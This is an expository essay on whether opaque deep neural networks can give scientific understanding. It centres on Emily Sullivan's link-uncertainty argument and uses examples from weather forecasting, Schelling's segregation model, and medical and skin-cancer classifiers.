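# Whether deep neural networks can explain the phenomena they predict

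## Networks, black boxes and two kinds of understanding

A deep neural network (network for short) is a computer model made of many layers of simple, connected units. A training procedure uses data to set the strengths of the connections. Scientists use networks to forecast the weather, diagnose disease and predict the shapes of proteins, often without knowing how the network gets from its input to its answer. Philosophers of science disagree about whether a person can use a network to understand why something happens or only to learn that it will happen.

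In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, the philosopher Claus Beisbart starts from weather forecasting. In 2021, Weyn and colleagues trained networks to forecast four variables, including the temperature two metres above the ground, on a global grid. Each network used the variables' values at two earlier times, plus some information on terrain and sunlight, to predict their values at the next two time steps. Although the researchers built in almost no meteorology, an ensemble of 32 such networks did only slightly worse than a leading physics-based model. In 2024, Price and colleagues reported networks that outperformed the traditional models.

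Suppose a forecaster uses a network of this kind to predict that a thunderstorm will reach a certain valley at four in the afternoon, and it does. Does the forecaster understand why the storm came? A colleague who got the same forecast from a conventional simulation could at least point to the equations of fluid motion that the programmers had built in. The forecaster with the network has a correct forecast and a very long list of numbers. Emily Sullivan, whose work set off much of the current debate, denies that failing to understand the network rules out understanding the storm through it. Judging whether she is right requires knowing what is inside a network and what it takes to understand why something happens.

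### How a network computes and learns

A unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule, the activation function, to the sum. In the perceptron, an early design that Rosenblatt published in 1958, this function returns one if the sum exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise.

Take a toy unit for forecasting storms. It has two inputs, both scaled to run from 0 to 1: the moisture of the air near the ground (x₁) and how sharply the air cools with height (x₂). Let the weights be 0.6 and 0.9 and the threshold 0.8, so that the unit returns one, meaning "storm", whenever

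0.6x₁ + 0.9x₂ > 0.8.

On Monday x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5. The sum is 0.48 + 0.45 = 0.93, and the unit returns one. On Tuesday the values are 0.5 and 0.4, the sum is 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66, and the unit returns zero.

Now suppose that storms came on both days, so the Tuesday answer was wrong. A simple training rule adds to each weight the product of the error (here 1 − 0 = 1), the input that the weight multiplies, and a step size, say 0.5. The first weight goes from 0.6 to 0.85 and the second from 0.9 to 1.1. Tuesday's sum becomes 0.425 + 0.44 = 0.865, which is above the threshold, and Monday's rises to 1.23, so that answer stays right. The procedure adjusted two numbers to make the answers match the record, without using any information about why moist air rises.

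A single unit of this sort can only separate stormy from quiet days with a straight line through the plane of possible values of x₁ and x₂. Networks overcome this limit by feeding the outputs of one layer of units into the next. In the usual arrangement, which Beisbart and Räz (2022) describe in *Philosophy of science at sea*, an input layer takes in the data, a series of hidden layers processes it, and an output layer delivers the prediction. Adding layers helps only if the activation function is nonlinear, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Modern networks mostly use functions that respond gradually, so that a tiny change in a weight makes a tiny change in the output. The training procedure can then calculate whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that does. It repeats this over many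 batches of examples, each paired with the correct answer.

Training selects one function f, from inputs X to outputs Y, out of the many that the network's architecture can express. The aim is for f to be right about new cases, and a high score on the training examples is poor evidence that it will be. A table pairing each past morning's weather with that afternoon's would score perfectly on those days but be useless for predicting tomorrow's weather, and a large enough network can come close to being such a table. Researchers therefore set some data aside before training and measure accuracy on these held-out test data. If the test cases come from the same source as the training cases, the share of correct answers estimates the probability that f(X) = Y for a new case. Success on data not used in training is called generalisation, and it depends only on whether the outputs are correct, regardless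 of how the network produces them.

### What people know about a trained network

People call neural networks black boxes, although their makers know the layout, the training data, the learning rule and the exact value of every weight. With enough patience, they could work out any output by hand, as with the toy unit. But according to Beisbart and Räz, so many units interact in such complicated ways that scientists cannot easily match the units' activity to features they recognise in the data. In the toy unit, the second weight is easy to interpret because it multiplies a measure of how much the air cools with height. Deep inside a large network, a weight multiplies the output of another unit, which depends in turn on the outputs of earlier units, and there may be no word for what that output measures. So even when researchers have all the weights, they often do not know what a network has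 learned or why it does so well.

Philosophers call this condition opacity, and the most widely used definition comes from Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially opaque if the person could not possibly know them, given the kind of being the person is. Opacity therefore depends on the person and on what counts as relevant. In Humphreys's example, one reader takes a step in a mathematical proof to be part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to include. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are so fast and complex that no human can examine and justify every element. The definition also applies to networks, since nobody can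 follow every step of training or every step from an input to an output.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel thinks that a computer's speed is not a real obstacle to understanding what it does. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, but anyone can read the record afterwards. Size is a real obstacle, because checking every step of a long program might take more than a lifetime. She also argues that someone who checked every step might still not see how the steps combine to produce the result.

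Creel therefore splits transparency, the opposite of opacity, into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a system carries out, meaning the high-level rules that take it from input to output. Climate models often lack it because programmers have patched them over the years with fixes not motivated by theory. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Without it, plain mistakes can go unnoticed. Cosmologists found errors in two standard software packages only when they ran the same model on both and compared the results. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware and data. For instance, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this. Having one kind of transparency does not guarantee having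 another.

Creel accepts that someone with the weights and an input image could trace every unit's response, at least in a smaller network, and in that sense know how the code does its work. But networks lack functional transparency, because people wrote the learning algorithm and know it well, but nobody wrote the rule that the learning arrives at. Some physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, worried about this when colleagues considered using networks to sort particle collisions. The detector's sorting procedure discards all but about 100 of the 600 million collisions it registers each second, and a physicist who cannot reconstruct why some were judged uninteresting cannot easily check what has been lost.

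Beisbart's *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (2026) supports a similar diagnosis. He finds that Humphreys' definition applies to some forms of machine learning but accounts for only part of what working scientists complain of. They also lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models. A scientist can know a network's weights and still be unable to say, for example, that a particular group of units responds to cold fronts.

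Opacity raises two worries that are easy to confuse, one about trust and one about understanding. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that researchers can establish the reliability of an opaque method without examining its inner workings, provided that other methods independently check its results. If they are right, a forecaster may have excellent grounds for trusting a network's storm forecast and still not understand why the storm is coming.

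### Understanding a model, and understanding with it

The forecaster might understand two things, the network and the storm. The storm is the network's target phenomenon, meaning what people use the model to predict or study. Understanding *of* a model means knowing how it works, while understanding *with* a model means using it to understand its target. Understanding of a model can clearly exist without understanding with it. We know exactly how the toy unit above works, but nobody will learn from it why storms form. The dispute is over whether people can understand a target with a model they don't understand. Beisbart and Räz set out the reasoning of those who think they cannot. On this view, a simple visualisation helps people understand a system because they easily grasp the visualisation itself, whereas an opaque model may classify a tumour correctly without advancing the science of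 tumours.

Henk de Regt gave this idea its best-known form, though he wrote about theories. According to Höhl's *Scientific Understanding*, he distinguishes understanding a theory, which is being able to use it, from understanding a phenomenon, which is having an adequate explanation of it. Understanding a phenomenon depends on understanding a theory, because scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that draws on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as particles hitting the walls of a container can see without calculating that heating it will raise the pressure. Nobody can see in this way, from the weights of a neural network that forecasts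 the weather, what a moister morning would lead to. They have to run the network, which means having a computer do the exact calculation.

This does not quite settle the matter against networks. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, hold that a theory's intelligibility depends on context and can change over time, so a community with different skills might find intelligible what today's meteorologists do not. De Regt also offers his test as one sufficient sign of intelligibility and allows that there may be others. A reviewer of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* objected in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* that the conditions are too easy to meet, since a just-so story could be intelligible, consistent and in line with the data.

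Networks challenge another of de Regt's claims, that a scientist who lacks an intelligible theory cannot predict successfully and can only guess. Weyn and colleagues' networks contained almost no meteorology, yet their forecasts were much better than guesses. De Regt could reply that the researchers had an intelligible theory of how to train networks. They did, but it was not a theory of the weather they were forecasting.

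Alison Hills goes further into what a person must be able to *do*. On her account, someone understands why p is the case if they correctly believe that q explains p and also have six abilities. Let p be the fact that a thunderstorm hit the valley. Let q be its explanation: warm, moist air lay near the ground beneath much colder air, and once something lifted it, its vapour condensed and released heat, which kept it warmer than its surroundings and drove it further up. Adapted to this case from the list that Beisbart reproduces, a person who understands why the storm came can

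1. follow this explanation when somebody else gives it;
2. give it in their own words;
3. conclude from the state of the air that a storm was coming, or probably coming;
4. draw the right conclusion for a similar but different state, such as drier air near the ground;
5. produce the explanation when told only that the storm came;
6. produce the right explanation for a similar but different event, such as a storm at midnight that a cold front set off.

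The forecaster with the network can enter data for a drier morning and get a different forecast for the afternoon, which looks a little like the ability to handle altered cases. But the forecaster cannot state what made the difference. In a related argument, *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* treats a wide range of correct predictions, including predictions about situations that have not occurred, as one criterion of understanding. It adds that a person may predict how something will behave without being able to make that knowledge explicit, and that science also requires the ability to explain.

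Kareem Khalifa doubts that understanding is a special ability. He thinks it depends on how close a person comes to scientific knowledge of an explanation. As Höhl describes his view, one person understands an event better than another, other things being equal, if they grasp more of its "explanatory nexus" or if their grasp comes closer to scientific knowledge. "Explanatory nexus" is Khalifa's term for all the correct explanations of the event and the relations between them. A correct explanation must cite something that makes a difference to the event. A person gains scientific knowledge of an explanation by considering the plausible rival explanations, comparing them using scientifically acceptable methods and evidence, and believing accordingly. Morita (2024) observes in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause* that whether understanding why reduces to knowledge is among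 the most debated questions in this field.

De Regt, Hills and Khalifa agree that a forecaster needs an explanation of a storm to understand why it came. This is called explanatory understanding, which means understanding why something is the case by having a correct explanation of it and being able to use that explanation. Beisbart has drawn five conditions from accounts like these and applied them to networks.

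### What explanations contain, and understanding without them

Philosophers have never agreed on what turns a description into an explanation, but four ingredients recur in their accounts. The first is a law of nature, which shows that an event was to be expected in the circumstances. The second is a cause, which brought the event about. The third is a mechanism, which consists of the parts involved and the organised activities through which they produce the event. The fourth is unification, which brings the event under a pattern of reasoning that also covers many others, as the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion apply to the atmosphere and to completely different systems.

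Jonathan Kvanvig describes objectual understanding, which is understanding of a subject, such as the climate or the Second World War. It consists in grasping how the parts of the subject are connected. In Beisbart's example, understanding ferromagnetism requires grasping how temperature, the magnet's visible behaviour and the underlying microphysics are connected. Some of the connections may be explanatory. Others may be logical or merely probabilistic, or one piece of information may be evidence for another. Grasping the explanatory connections amounts to explanatory understanding, which is therefore part of objectual understanding, but a person can grasp some of the other connections without it.

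A harbour master who has kept a weather diary for thirty years but never read a book on physics might know that a falling barometer, a shift in the wind and thickening high cloud tend to occur together, that the barometer usually moves first, and that a fall with no shift in the wind seldom brings bad weather. She can infer the others from any one of these signs and notice when one doesn't fit. By Kvanvig's standard, she has some objectual understanding of the local weather. But if asked why Tuesday's storm came, she could only say that the barometer was falling. This doesn't explain the storm, because barometers do not cause storms, and holding the needle still would not have prevented this one.

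Philosophers disagree about whether what the harbour master has counts as understanding. Finnur Dellsén agrees with Kvanvig that understanding does not require explanation, but he ties it to grasping a good enough model of what depends on what. The harbour master does worse by that standard, since the storm does not depend on her barometer. Höhl argues that scientists, at least, never understand a phenomenon without an explanation. Khalifa's *The Role of Explanation in Understanding* takes a middle position in reply to Peter Lipton, who had collected examples of understanding without explanation. Khalifa answers that such examples are consistent with explanation being the ideal, so one should judge any other sort of understanding by how nearly it gives what a good explanation would. On this view, which seems sensible, the harbour master has some understanding, and a meteorologist who knows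 why the signs go together has more.

Philosophers disagree about what "correct" means in the definition of explanatory understanding. Hills requires a true explanation. De Regt requires only that it fit the observations, and Catherine Elgin has argued that understanding can rest on falsehoods. Many cases in the history of science support her. For example, people explain the tides by Newton's theory of gravitation, which is strictly speaking false, yet it would be odd to say that they do not understand the tides. Beisbart leaves the question open and excludes only explanations that are wrong in every respect. The dispute matters for networks because a network can fit the observations very closely even if nothing inside it corresponds to how the world works.

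An explanation can also fall short of correctness because nobody has confirmed it yet. A how-possibly explanation describes what *could* produce a phenomenon, and a how-actually explanation describes what does produce it. Sunlight on the western slope could have set off the storm in the valley by sending warm air up over the ridge, or a cold front could have set it off by moving in underneath the warm air. Both accounts are useful because they give the meteorologist something to look for. The network's accurate forecast is consistent with both, but wind and temperature readings from that afternoon might show which one is right.

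## The case that opacity is not what blocks understanding

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that people can understand a phenomenon by using a model whose workings they do not know, provided that enough evidence connects the model to the phenomenon. This evidence comes from outside the model, as with wind and temperature readings that can show which of two accounts of a storm is right. When a network gives little understanding, Sullivan mainly blames a lack of such evidence.

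Many philosophers of science have held that simple, idealised models give the most understanding, because people can see how they work and which parts make a difference. By that standard, a scientist who replaces a simple model with a network gains accuracy but loses understanding. Sullivan disputes this without relying on a particular theory of explanation. She assumes only that explaining why something happens helps people understand why, and asks whether not knowing how a model works hinders that understanding.

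### Steps that nobody needs to see

Sullivan starts with two programs that compute factorials. The factorial of a whole number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it, so the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. A recursive program treats the factorial of 4 as 4 times the factorial of 3, the factorial of 3 as 3 times the factorial of 2, and so on down to 1. It stores these unfinished multiplications and carries them out once it reaches 1. An iterative program instead keeps a running product, which goes from 1 to 2 to 6 to 24. The two programs always give the same answer, but they use the computer's memory differently, and an engineer who wants to track the state of the calculation at every point will prefer the iterative one.

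Suppose a climate model calculates factorials. A scientist who uses the model to explain a pattern of rainfall does not need to know which method the programmer chose to calculate them. Sullivan calls this kind of ignorance an implementation black box, meaning that the scientist knows what a step does but not how the computer carries it out.

Implementation black boxes exist at many levels, because each step of an algorithm usually has steps of its own. Someone who reads the iterative program can see the loop but not how the machine multiplies two numbers. At the highest level, people know only the algorithm's inputs and outputs. Sullivan agrees that a model this opaque gives very little understanding. Even then, how much the opacity matters depends on what people already know. Someone familiar with factorials loses little by not seeing inside a box that computes them, but someone who has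 never heard of factorials would learn almost nothing from it.

### Schelling's checkerboard

Her main example is a model that the economist Thomas Schelling used to study whether individual choices about where to live could separate two groups without anyone organising it. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) scattered 138 counters at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, half of them in each of two colours. A counter was discontented if fewer than half of its neighbours on the eight surrounding squares had its own colour. Schelling moved each discontented counter to the nearest empty square where at least half of its neighbours would match it. These moves made some other counters discontented, so he continued until no discontented counters were left.

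At the start, 43 counters were discontented, and the average counter had about as many neighbours of the other colour as of its own. At the end of one run, at least four-fifths of the average counter's neighbours were its own colour. The number of counters with no neighbour of the other colour had risen from 13 to 54, though no counter needed such uniform neighbours to be content.

Schelling got a different final pattern when he worked from the upper left corner than when he worked from the centre outwards, but both boards were strikingly segregated. Sullivan concludes that people can learn from the model without following a particular coin around the board. It also doesn't matter whether they run it in one programming language or another, or with pennies and nickels on paper.

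The threshold for like neighbours matters a great deal, however. Sullivan describes a version in which each counter requires at least 30% of its neighbours to be like it, and reports that the board becomes segregated. In Schelling's own runs with equal numbers of each colour, a threshold of about one-third produced only slight segregation, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one. A threshold of one-half produced at least four like neighbours for each unlike one. This does not damage Sullivan's argument, but it shows that a user has to take the threshold into account, even though they can ignore the order of the moves.

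In 1971, Schelling's checkerboard model gave a how-possibly explanation. It showed that fairly mild preferences *could* segregate a city, but not that they had segregated Chicago. Schelling himself set aside organised discrimination and income differences, and allowed that his own mechanism might rank third among the three as a matter of social concern. The model had what Sullivan calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to its target phenomenon. If research had shown that institutional racism caused all real segregation, the checkerboard would have explained none of it, however well people understood how the model worked.

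The evidence came two decades later, when the geographer William Clark compared the model with surveys of where people wanted to live. In *Residential Preferences and Neighborhood Racial Segregation* (1991), he found that real preferences differed in mathematical form from those Schelling had assumed, but still made stable mixed neighbourhoods unlikely. His *Residential preferences and residential choices in a multiethnic context* (1992) concluded that people's preference for their own group, combined with their habit of moving only short distances, would probably keep American cities divided. Sullivan calls this limited evidence that preferences are an actual cause of segregation.

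"Limited" is the right word. *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model* (Clark and Fossett, 2008) reports a survey in Los Angeles that asked people to fill in an ideal neighbourhood around their own home. The share who gave their own group at least three of the eight adjacent homes ranged from 60% of black respondents to 75% of Asian respondents. Those answers are compatible with demands anywhere from about one-third upwards, which includes the range between 35% and 50% where Schelling found that segregation rises steeply. The survey also asked for people's ideal, which may be higher than the minimum they would accept. Clark and Fossett concede that researchers have been unable to separate the effects of preferences in real cities from those of housing discrimination. *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change* (Davis, Easton and Thies, 2025) points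 out that most economic research on the subject ignores the influence of nearby areas, which is central to the checkerboard version of Schelling's theory. So link uncertainty comes in degrees, and a good deal of it remains in Sullivan's own model case after fifty years.

Sullivan argues that the model is still needed once the link is secure, answering her own worry that the surveys then do all the explaining. For Schelling's model, she is clearly right. A survey can record that people want half their neighbours to be like them, but it can't show what happens when thousands of people act on that wish and each move changes other people's neighbourhoods. She adds that even if models were only temporary tools, it would not follow that people must know how a model works to learn from it.

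A dispute in sociology casts doubt on the claim that a model's implementation can remain opaque without blocking understanding. In *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (2006), Bruch and Mare simulated a city of 250,000 dwellings. They reported high segregation only when people had a sharp threshold and regarded all neighbourhoods on the same side of it as equally good. Their survey data suggested that people's preferences are graded, so the result cast doubt on whether Schelling's model applies to real cities. Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy challenged the result, finding that graded preferences can also segregate a city if they are strong enough. In *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008), Bruch and Mare acknowledged errors in their earlier article and confirmed their critics' finding with corrected code. They still maintained that the form of people's preferences affects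 segregation.

A fault in the code had therefore changed a conclusion about cities. Sullivan allows for such cases, since she says implementation matters whenever low-level details affect the high-level result. But someone has to find out whether those details affect it. Other sociologists could check the simulation because the rule was public and they could program it again. Nobody can do quite the same for a trained network, because nobody has written down the rule it follows.

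### How black is the box?

Joel Dudley, who helped build one of the medical networks in Sullivan's comparison, said that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Sullivan thinks he understated what modellers know. They know the network's layout, the data and the learning rule. They also know why they use techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it does not depend on quirks of the examples, and they test the result on new cases. They can also investigate a trained network indirectly. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that contributed most to an output, and can show, for instance, that a network is separating dogs from wolves by the snow in the background.

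Sullivan infers that networks are not black boxes at the highest level. Modellers don't know why training settled on certain weights, but she compares this to not knowing which coin moves next on the checkerboard.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Someone who uses the factorial program or the checkerboard has what Creel calls functional transparency: they know the rule and lack only the details of how it is carried out. A network's user knows the training procedure that produced the rule, and that procedure is much the same for moles as for thunderstorms. Sullivan answers in a footnote that generality is no defect, since the core of Schelling's model applies to any kind of clustering. But Schelling's rule identifies what drives the clustering in each application, namely a demand for similar neighbours. Knowing that training reduces errors step by step does not reveal what distinguishes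 a cancerous mole. Saliency maps and similar methods therefore have to supply most of the high-level knowledge that Sullivan's argument needs, and Räz and Beisbart deny that current knowledge of networks is enough for explanatory understanding.

### Three networks

Sullivan's comparison involves three networks that predict very different things.

*Deep Patient* (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016) used the electronic health records of about 700,000 patients at Mount Sinai in New York to train a stack of three autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct their input from a damaged copy. An autoencoder has to pick up regularities in the data to do this well, and its inner layer then provides a condensed description of each patient. Separate classifiers used these descriptions to predict disease. The researchers tested the system on 76,214 patients and 78 diseases, using records up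 to 2013 to predict new diagnoses in 2014.

The system outperformed the older methods it was compared with by up to 15%, according to the review *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine*. How well it did in absolute terms depends on the measure. Another review, *The Revival of the Notes Field*, reports an accuracy of 0.93, an AUC of 0.77 and an F-score of 0.18. The accuracy makes the system look better than it is, because most patients do not develop most diseases, so a program that always answered "no" would also be right most of the time. The AUC means that the system gave a patient who went on to develop a disease a higher risk than one who did not about 77% of the time. The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the system catches most future cases with few false alarms.

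Sullivan puts Deep Patient in the middle of her scale. Medical knowledge guided its design: the researchers left out HIV, for instance, because behaviour plays such a large part in who contracts it. But the system was unexpectedly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. The researchers suspected the reason was that doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. To Sullivan, this suggests that the system partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests rather than how disease develops. She thinks it can show *how it is possible* to predict schizophrenia from medical records, and can suggest correlations worth investigating, but cannot yet explain why anybody becomes ill.

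A network for diagnosing skin cancer is at the favourable end. *Dermatologist-Level Classification of Skin Cancer with Deep Neural Networks* (Esteva et al., 2017) describes a network that had already learned to classify everyday photographs and was then trained on 129,450 clinical images covering more than 2,000 skin diseases. It was compared with 21 dermatologists on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The network did at least as well as the average dermatologist both at telling melanomas from harmless moles and at telling the most common skin cancers from harmless growths. According to Sullivan, link uncertainty is low here because dermatologists already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, and they decide whether to biopsy a mole by looking at it. She thinks physicians can use the network to understand and explain why a particular mole calls for a biopsy.

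In a 2018 paper in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, Wang and Kosinski used a neural network to guess people's sexual orientation from their faces. They collected more than 35,000 photographs of white American men and women from a dating website. An existing face-recognition network turned each face into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model used the numbers to estimate whether the person was gay. Given one photograph each of a gay person and a straight person, the system picked out the gay person 81% of the time for men and 74% for women. With five photographs of each person, the figures were 91% and 83%. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. Every pair contained exactly one gay person, so these results do not mean that the system could identify nine out of ten gay men in a crowd.

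Wang and Kosinski took the result to support the theory that sexual orientation depends on exposure to certain hormones before birth, and that these hormones also affect the shape of the face. Sullivan finds almost no evidence connecting the network to that theory. Wang and Kosinski themselves said that many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of dating photographs. The study also treated orientation as fixed and binary, and took openly gay users of a dating site to represent all gay people. Independent evidence for the theory was mixed at best. The network may show how it is possible to guess someone's declared orientation from a photograph, though some critics Sullivan cites doubt even that.

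### What the comparison proves

Laid out as an argument, the comparison goes like this:

1. The three networks are equally opaque.
2. They do not give equal understanding of their targets.
3. If models are alike in some respect, that respect cannot account for a difference between them.
4. So something other than opacity accounts for the difference in understanding.

Sullivan proposes that link uncertainty accounts for the difference in understanding between the networks, since it is low for the skin network, higher for Deep Patient and very high for the orientation network. In a 2022 talk, *Link Uncertainty and ML*, she said that any difference in understanding between the skin and orientation networks "must be due to something other than opacity".

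The first premise is only roughly true. Deep Patient passes its condensed descriptions to separate classifiers, and the orientation system combines a network with a simple statistical model, whereas Esteva and colleagues used a single network to go from image to diagnosis. A doctor can also take in a saliency map of a mole more easily than a list of medical codes. But nobody thinks the skin network gives more understanding because it is more transparent, so these small differences in opacity don't undermine the argument.

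Whether the second premise holds depends on what we want to understand. An irregular border is a sign of melanoma, not a cause. In later work, Sullivan suggests that we can learn from the network that a particular mole would not have been a melanoma if it had lacked certain visual patterns. This is reasonable as a claim about evidence. But painting over a mole does not cure it, so as a claim about causes, it resembles saying that a storm would not have come if the barometer had stayed up. The skin network may therefore help someone understand why a doctor should take a biopsy, but not why the patient has cancer. That is enough for Sullivan's ranking, although the best case in the ranking then offers only modest understanding.

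Opacity may still limit understanding even if this conclusion is right. Suppose we could score a network's transparency and its link to its target from 0 to 1, and the understanding it provides equaled the lower score. If the orientation network, Deep Patient and the skin network all had a transparency of 0.5, and their links scored 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, they would provide understanding of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The differences would come entirely from the links, as Sullivan says. Yet opacity would limit the understanding the skin network provides, since raising its transparency to 0.8 would raise that understanding to 0.8. If understanding depended on the link alone, the scores would be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the ranking would be the same, so comparing equally opaque models can't distinguish between these possibilities.

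In her abstract, Sullivan denies that a model's black-box nature limits how much understanding it provides. But she also writes that a lack of evidence for the link between the model and the phenomenon "primarily" prevents understanding, which means opacity could still limit it to some degree. Her comparison supports the second claim much better than the first.

Testing the first would require keeping the link fixed and varying the transparency. The checkerboard is a test of this kind, since watching each coin adds nothing, but there the user knows the rule from the start. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022) discusses a case that provides a better test. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A neural network was the most accurate model. But a more transparent model, which used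 the same data and readable rules, showed that patients with asthma had a very low risk of death. Their risk was low because hospitals put them straight into intensive care, so sending them home could have killed them. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern and did not put the network into use.

Sullivan rightly treats this as a case of high link uncertainty, because the data showed who died after hospital treatment, while the question was who would die without it. But the researchers discovered this mismatch by reading a transparent model. The network had the same data and the same target, and its accuracy did not reveal the mismatch. So transparency at least helps people find out how good the link is.

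### Rulers and ink

Later tests of skin-cancer networks, the case where Sullivan considered the link strongest, support the same conclusion. In 2018, Narla and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original network, reported in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* that their algorithm was more likely to classify a growth as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Dermatologists tend to measure growths that worry them, so rulers were correlated with cancer in the training images.

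Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial network for a similar fault. They photographed 107 harmless moles before and after marking the nearby skin with the purple ink that surgeons use. The network wrongly flagged about 16% of the moles as melanomas before the marking and about 54% after it. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures, the false alarms fell again.

Sullivan's claim that the link is strong needs evidence that a mole's appearance is related to melanoma and that a given network responds to that appearance. Dermatology provides excellent evidence for the first but none for the second. A doctor who used Winkler and colleagues' network to explain why a patient needed a biopsy might have cited the mole's colour and outline when the network was actually responding to a purple line next to it. Accuracy on ordinary test images would not have revealed the mistake,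 since rulers and ink can help a network classify those images correctly.

Sullivan had already granted that the original network was unreliable on darker skin because its training images mostly showed white skin. She held that this narrows the population in which the network gives understanding, as often happens in medicine. Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) confirmed the problem in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, finding that three skin-disease algorithms did much worse on a varied set of images than in their original tests, particularly on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Narrowing the population solves that kind of problem, but not the problem of rulers in the images, which mislead the network even about the patients it was meant for.

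Winkler and colleagues' study supports her view in one respect. They found the fault without examining the network's weights, by changing one thing in the photographs and watching the output, as one might test a drug whose chemistry is unknown. So the knowledge people need may be quite high-level, as she says. But it is still knowledge of the network, and until somebody has it, evidence about moles can't establish that the network is tracking moles.

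### The exchange with Shech and Tamir

Other philosophers have tried to make the idea of a link more precise. In *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, Shech and Tamir (2023) distinguish two ways a model's details can fail to matter. Some details have nothing to do with the target, like the colour of the ink on a map. Others do concern the target, but an approximate version is enough for some purposes, like the arrangement of the stations on a subway map. Shech and Tamir also argue that studying a network's hidden layers directly can improve understanding of the target.

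Sullivan (2022), in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, replies that the two sorts of detail do not differ in kind. A program that draws a map of New York's subway must get the connections between stations right, but how it computes them is a matter of implementation. Whether a detail is relevant depends on what someone wants to understand. Even the choice of programming language matters to an engineer who wants to know why a system crashes. This seems right, but it makes her account less simple than it was in her first paper. She now says the central question is which aspects of a model's workings people need to know to reduce link uncertainty in a given case. That makes some knowledge of the model part of securing the link.

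They also distinguish two ways a link can fail. It fails empirically if there is no evidence that the model is connected to its target, and representationally if the data do not properly represent the target. Sullivan largely accepts this and offers the pneumonia network as an example. The network had found a real connection between asthma and survival, but in data on people who had received intensive care. She suspects that the distinction doesn't affect how opacity relates to understanding.

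Shech and Tamir disagree with Sullivan most deeply about what people can use a network to understand. Shech and Tamir propose that the target of this understanding is always the relationships between features in the data. A network could then help people understand *that* certain entries in a medical record go together with schizophrenia, but it would be a mistake to expect it to explain why. Sullivan objects that this turns understanding the world into understanding the model. On her account, scientists use relationships in data as a means to something else, and a network leads people to an explanation that evidence from outside the network then has to support. She adds that this is why most networks provide only how-possibly explanations.

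Her objection is a little unfair, since a correlation among Mount Sinai's patients is a fact about those patients and not about Deep Patient. But she has good reason to want more than correlations, because otherwise the comparison with Schelling would fail. His model offered a possible *cause* of segregation, whereas Deep Patient shows that a *prediction* of schizophrenia is possible, and a successful prediction need not suggest what might cause the illness. Sullivan examined how networks represent their targets in a 2024 paper, and *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen 2026) criticises her analogy between networks and simple models like Schelling's.

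Sullivan considers the possibility that some networks cannot answer any explanatory question. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits may be useful only for prediction. She replies that this would be because of the task, not opacity. That is a fair defence of her thesis, but it leaves the thesis compatible with most networks explaining nothing.

### When the stakes are high

Sullivan's first paper left open how the risk of harm affects understanding, a question she took up in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022). Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Many philosophers hold that people should demand more evidence for a hypothesis when a mistake would do more harm. People have used theories that read character from the face to justify racism, sexism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination in much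 of the world. Sullivan concludes that accepting the orientation network as evidence about the origins of sexual orientation requires an unusually strong case.

Part of this burden concerns the link, for which researchers need better data and more independent evidence that the dependencies they have found hold in the world. The other part is what Sullivan calls the internal problem of opacity. Scientists deliberately build dependencies into a conventional model, such as the effect of temperature on pressure, but they have to extract a network's dependencies after training and then check that the extracted description is faithful to what the network does. When the stakes are high, Sullivan says, this check has to meet a higher standard and the network has to be more transparent. She reports that saliency maps showed the orientation network relying heavily on features such as makeup and hairstyle.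 The dependency that mattered was therefore mostly about grooming, whereas the hormone theory needed one about face shape.

Such methods also have limits. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, points out that saliency maps for different answers can look the same, and argues that nobody should use opaque models for high-stakes decisions when equally accurate transparent ones are available. Sullivan's view is less strict. She thinks the present limits of these methods can prevent understanding when a mistake would have serious social consequences, but do not stop people from using networks to understand some low-stakes phenomena.

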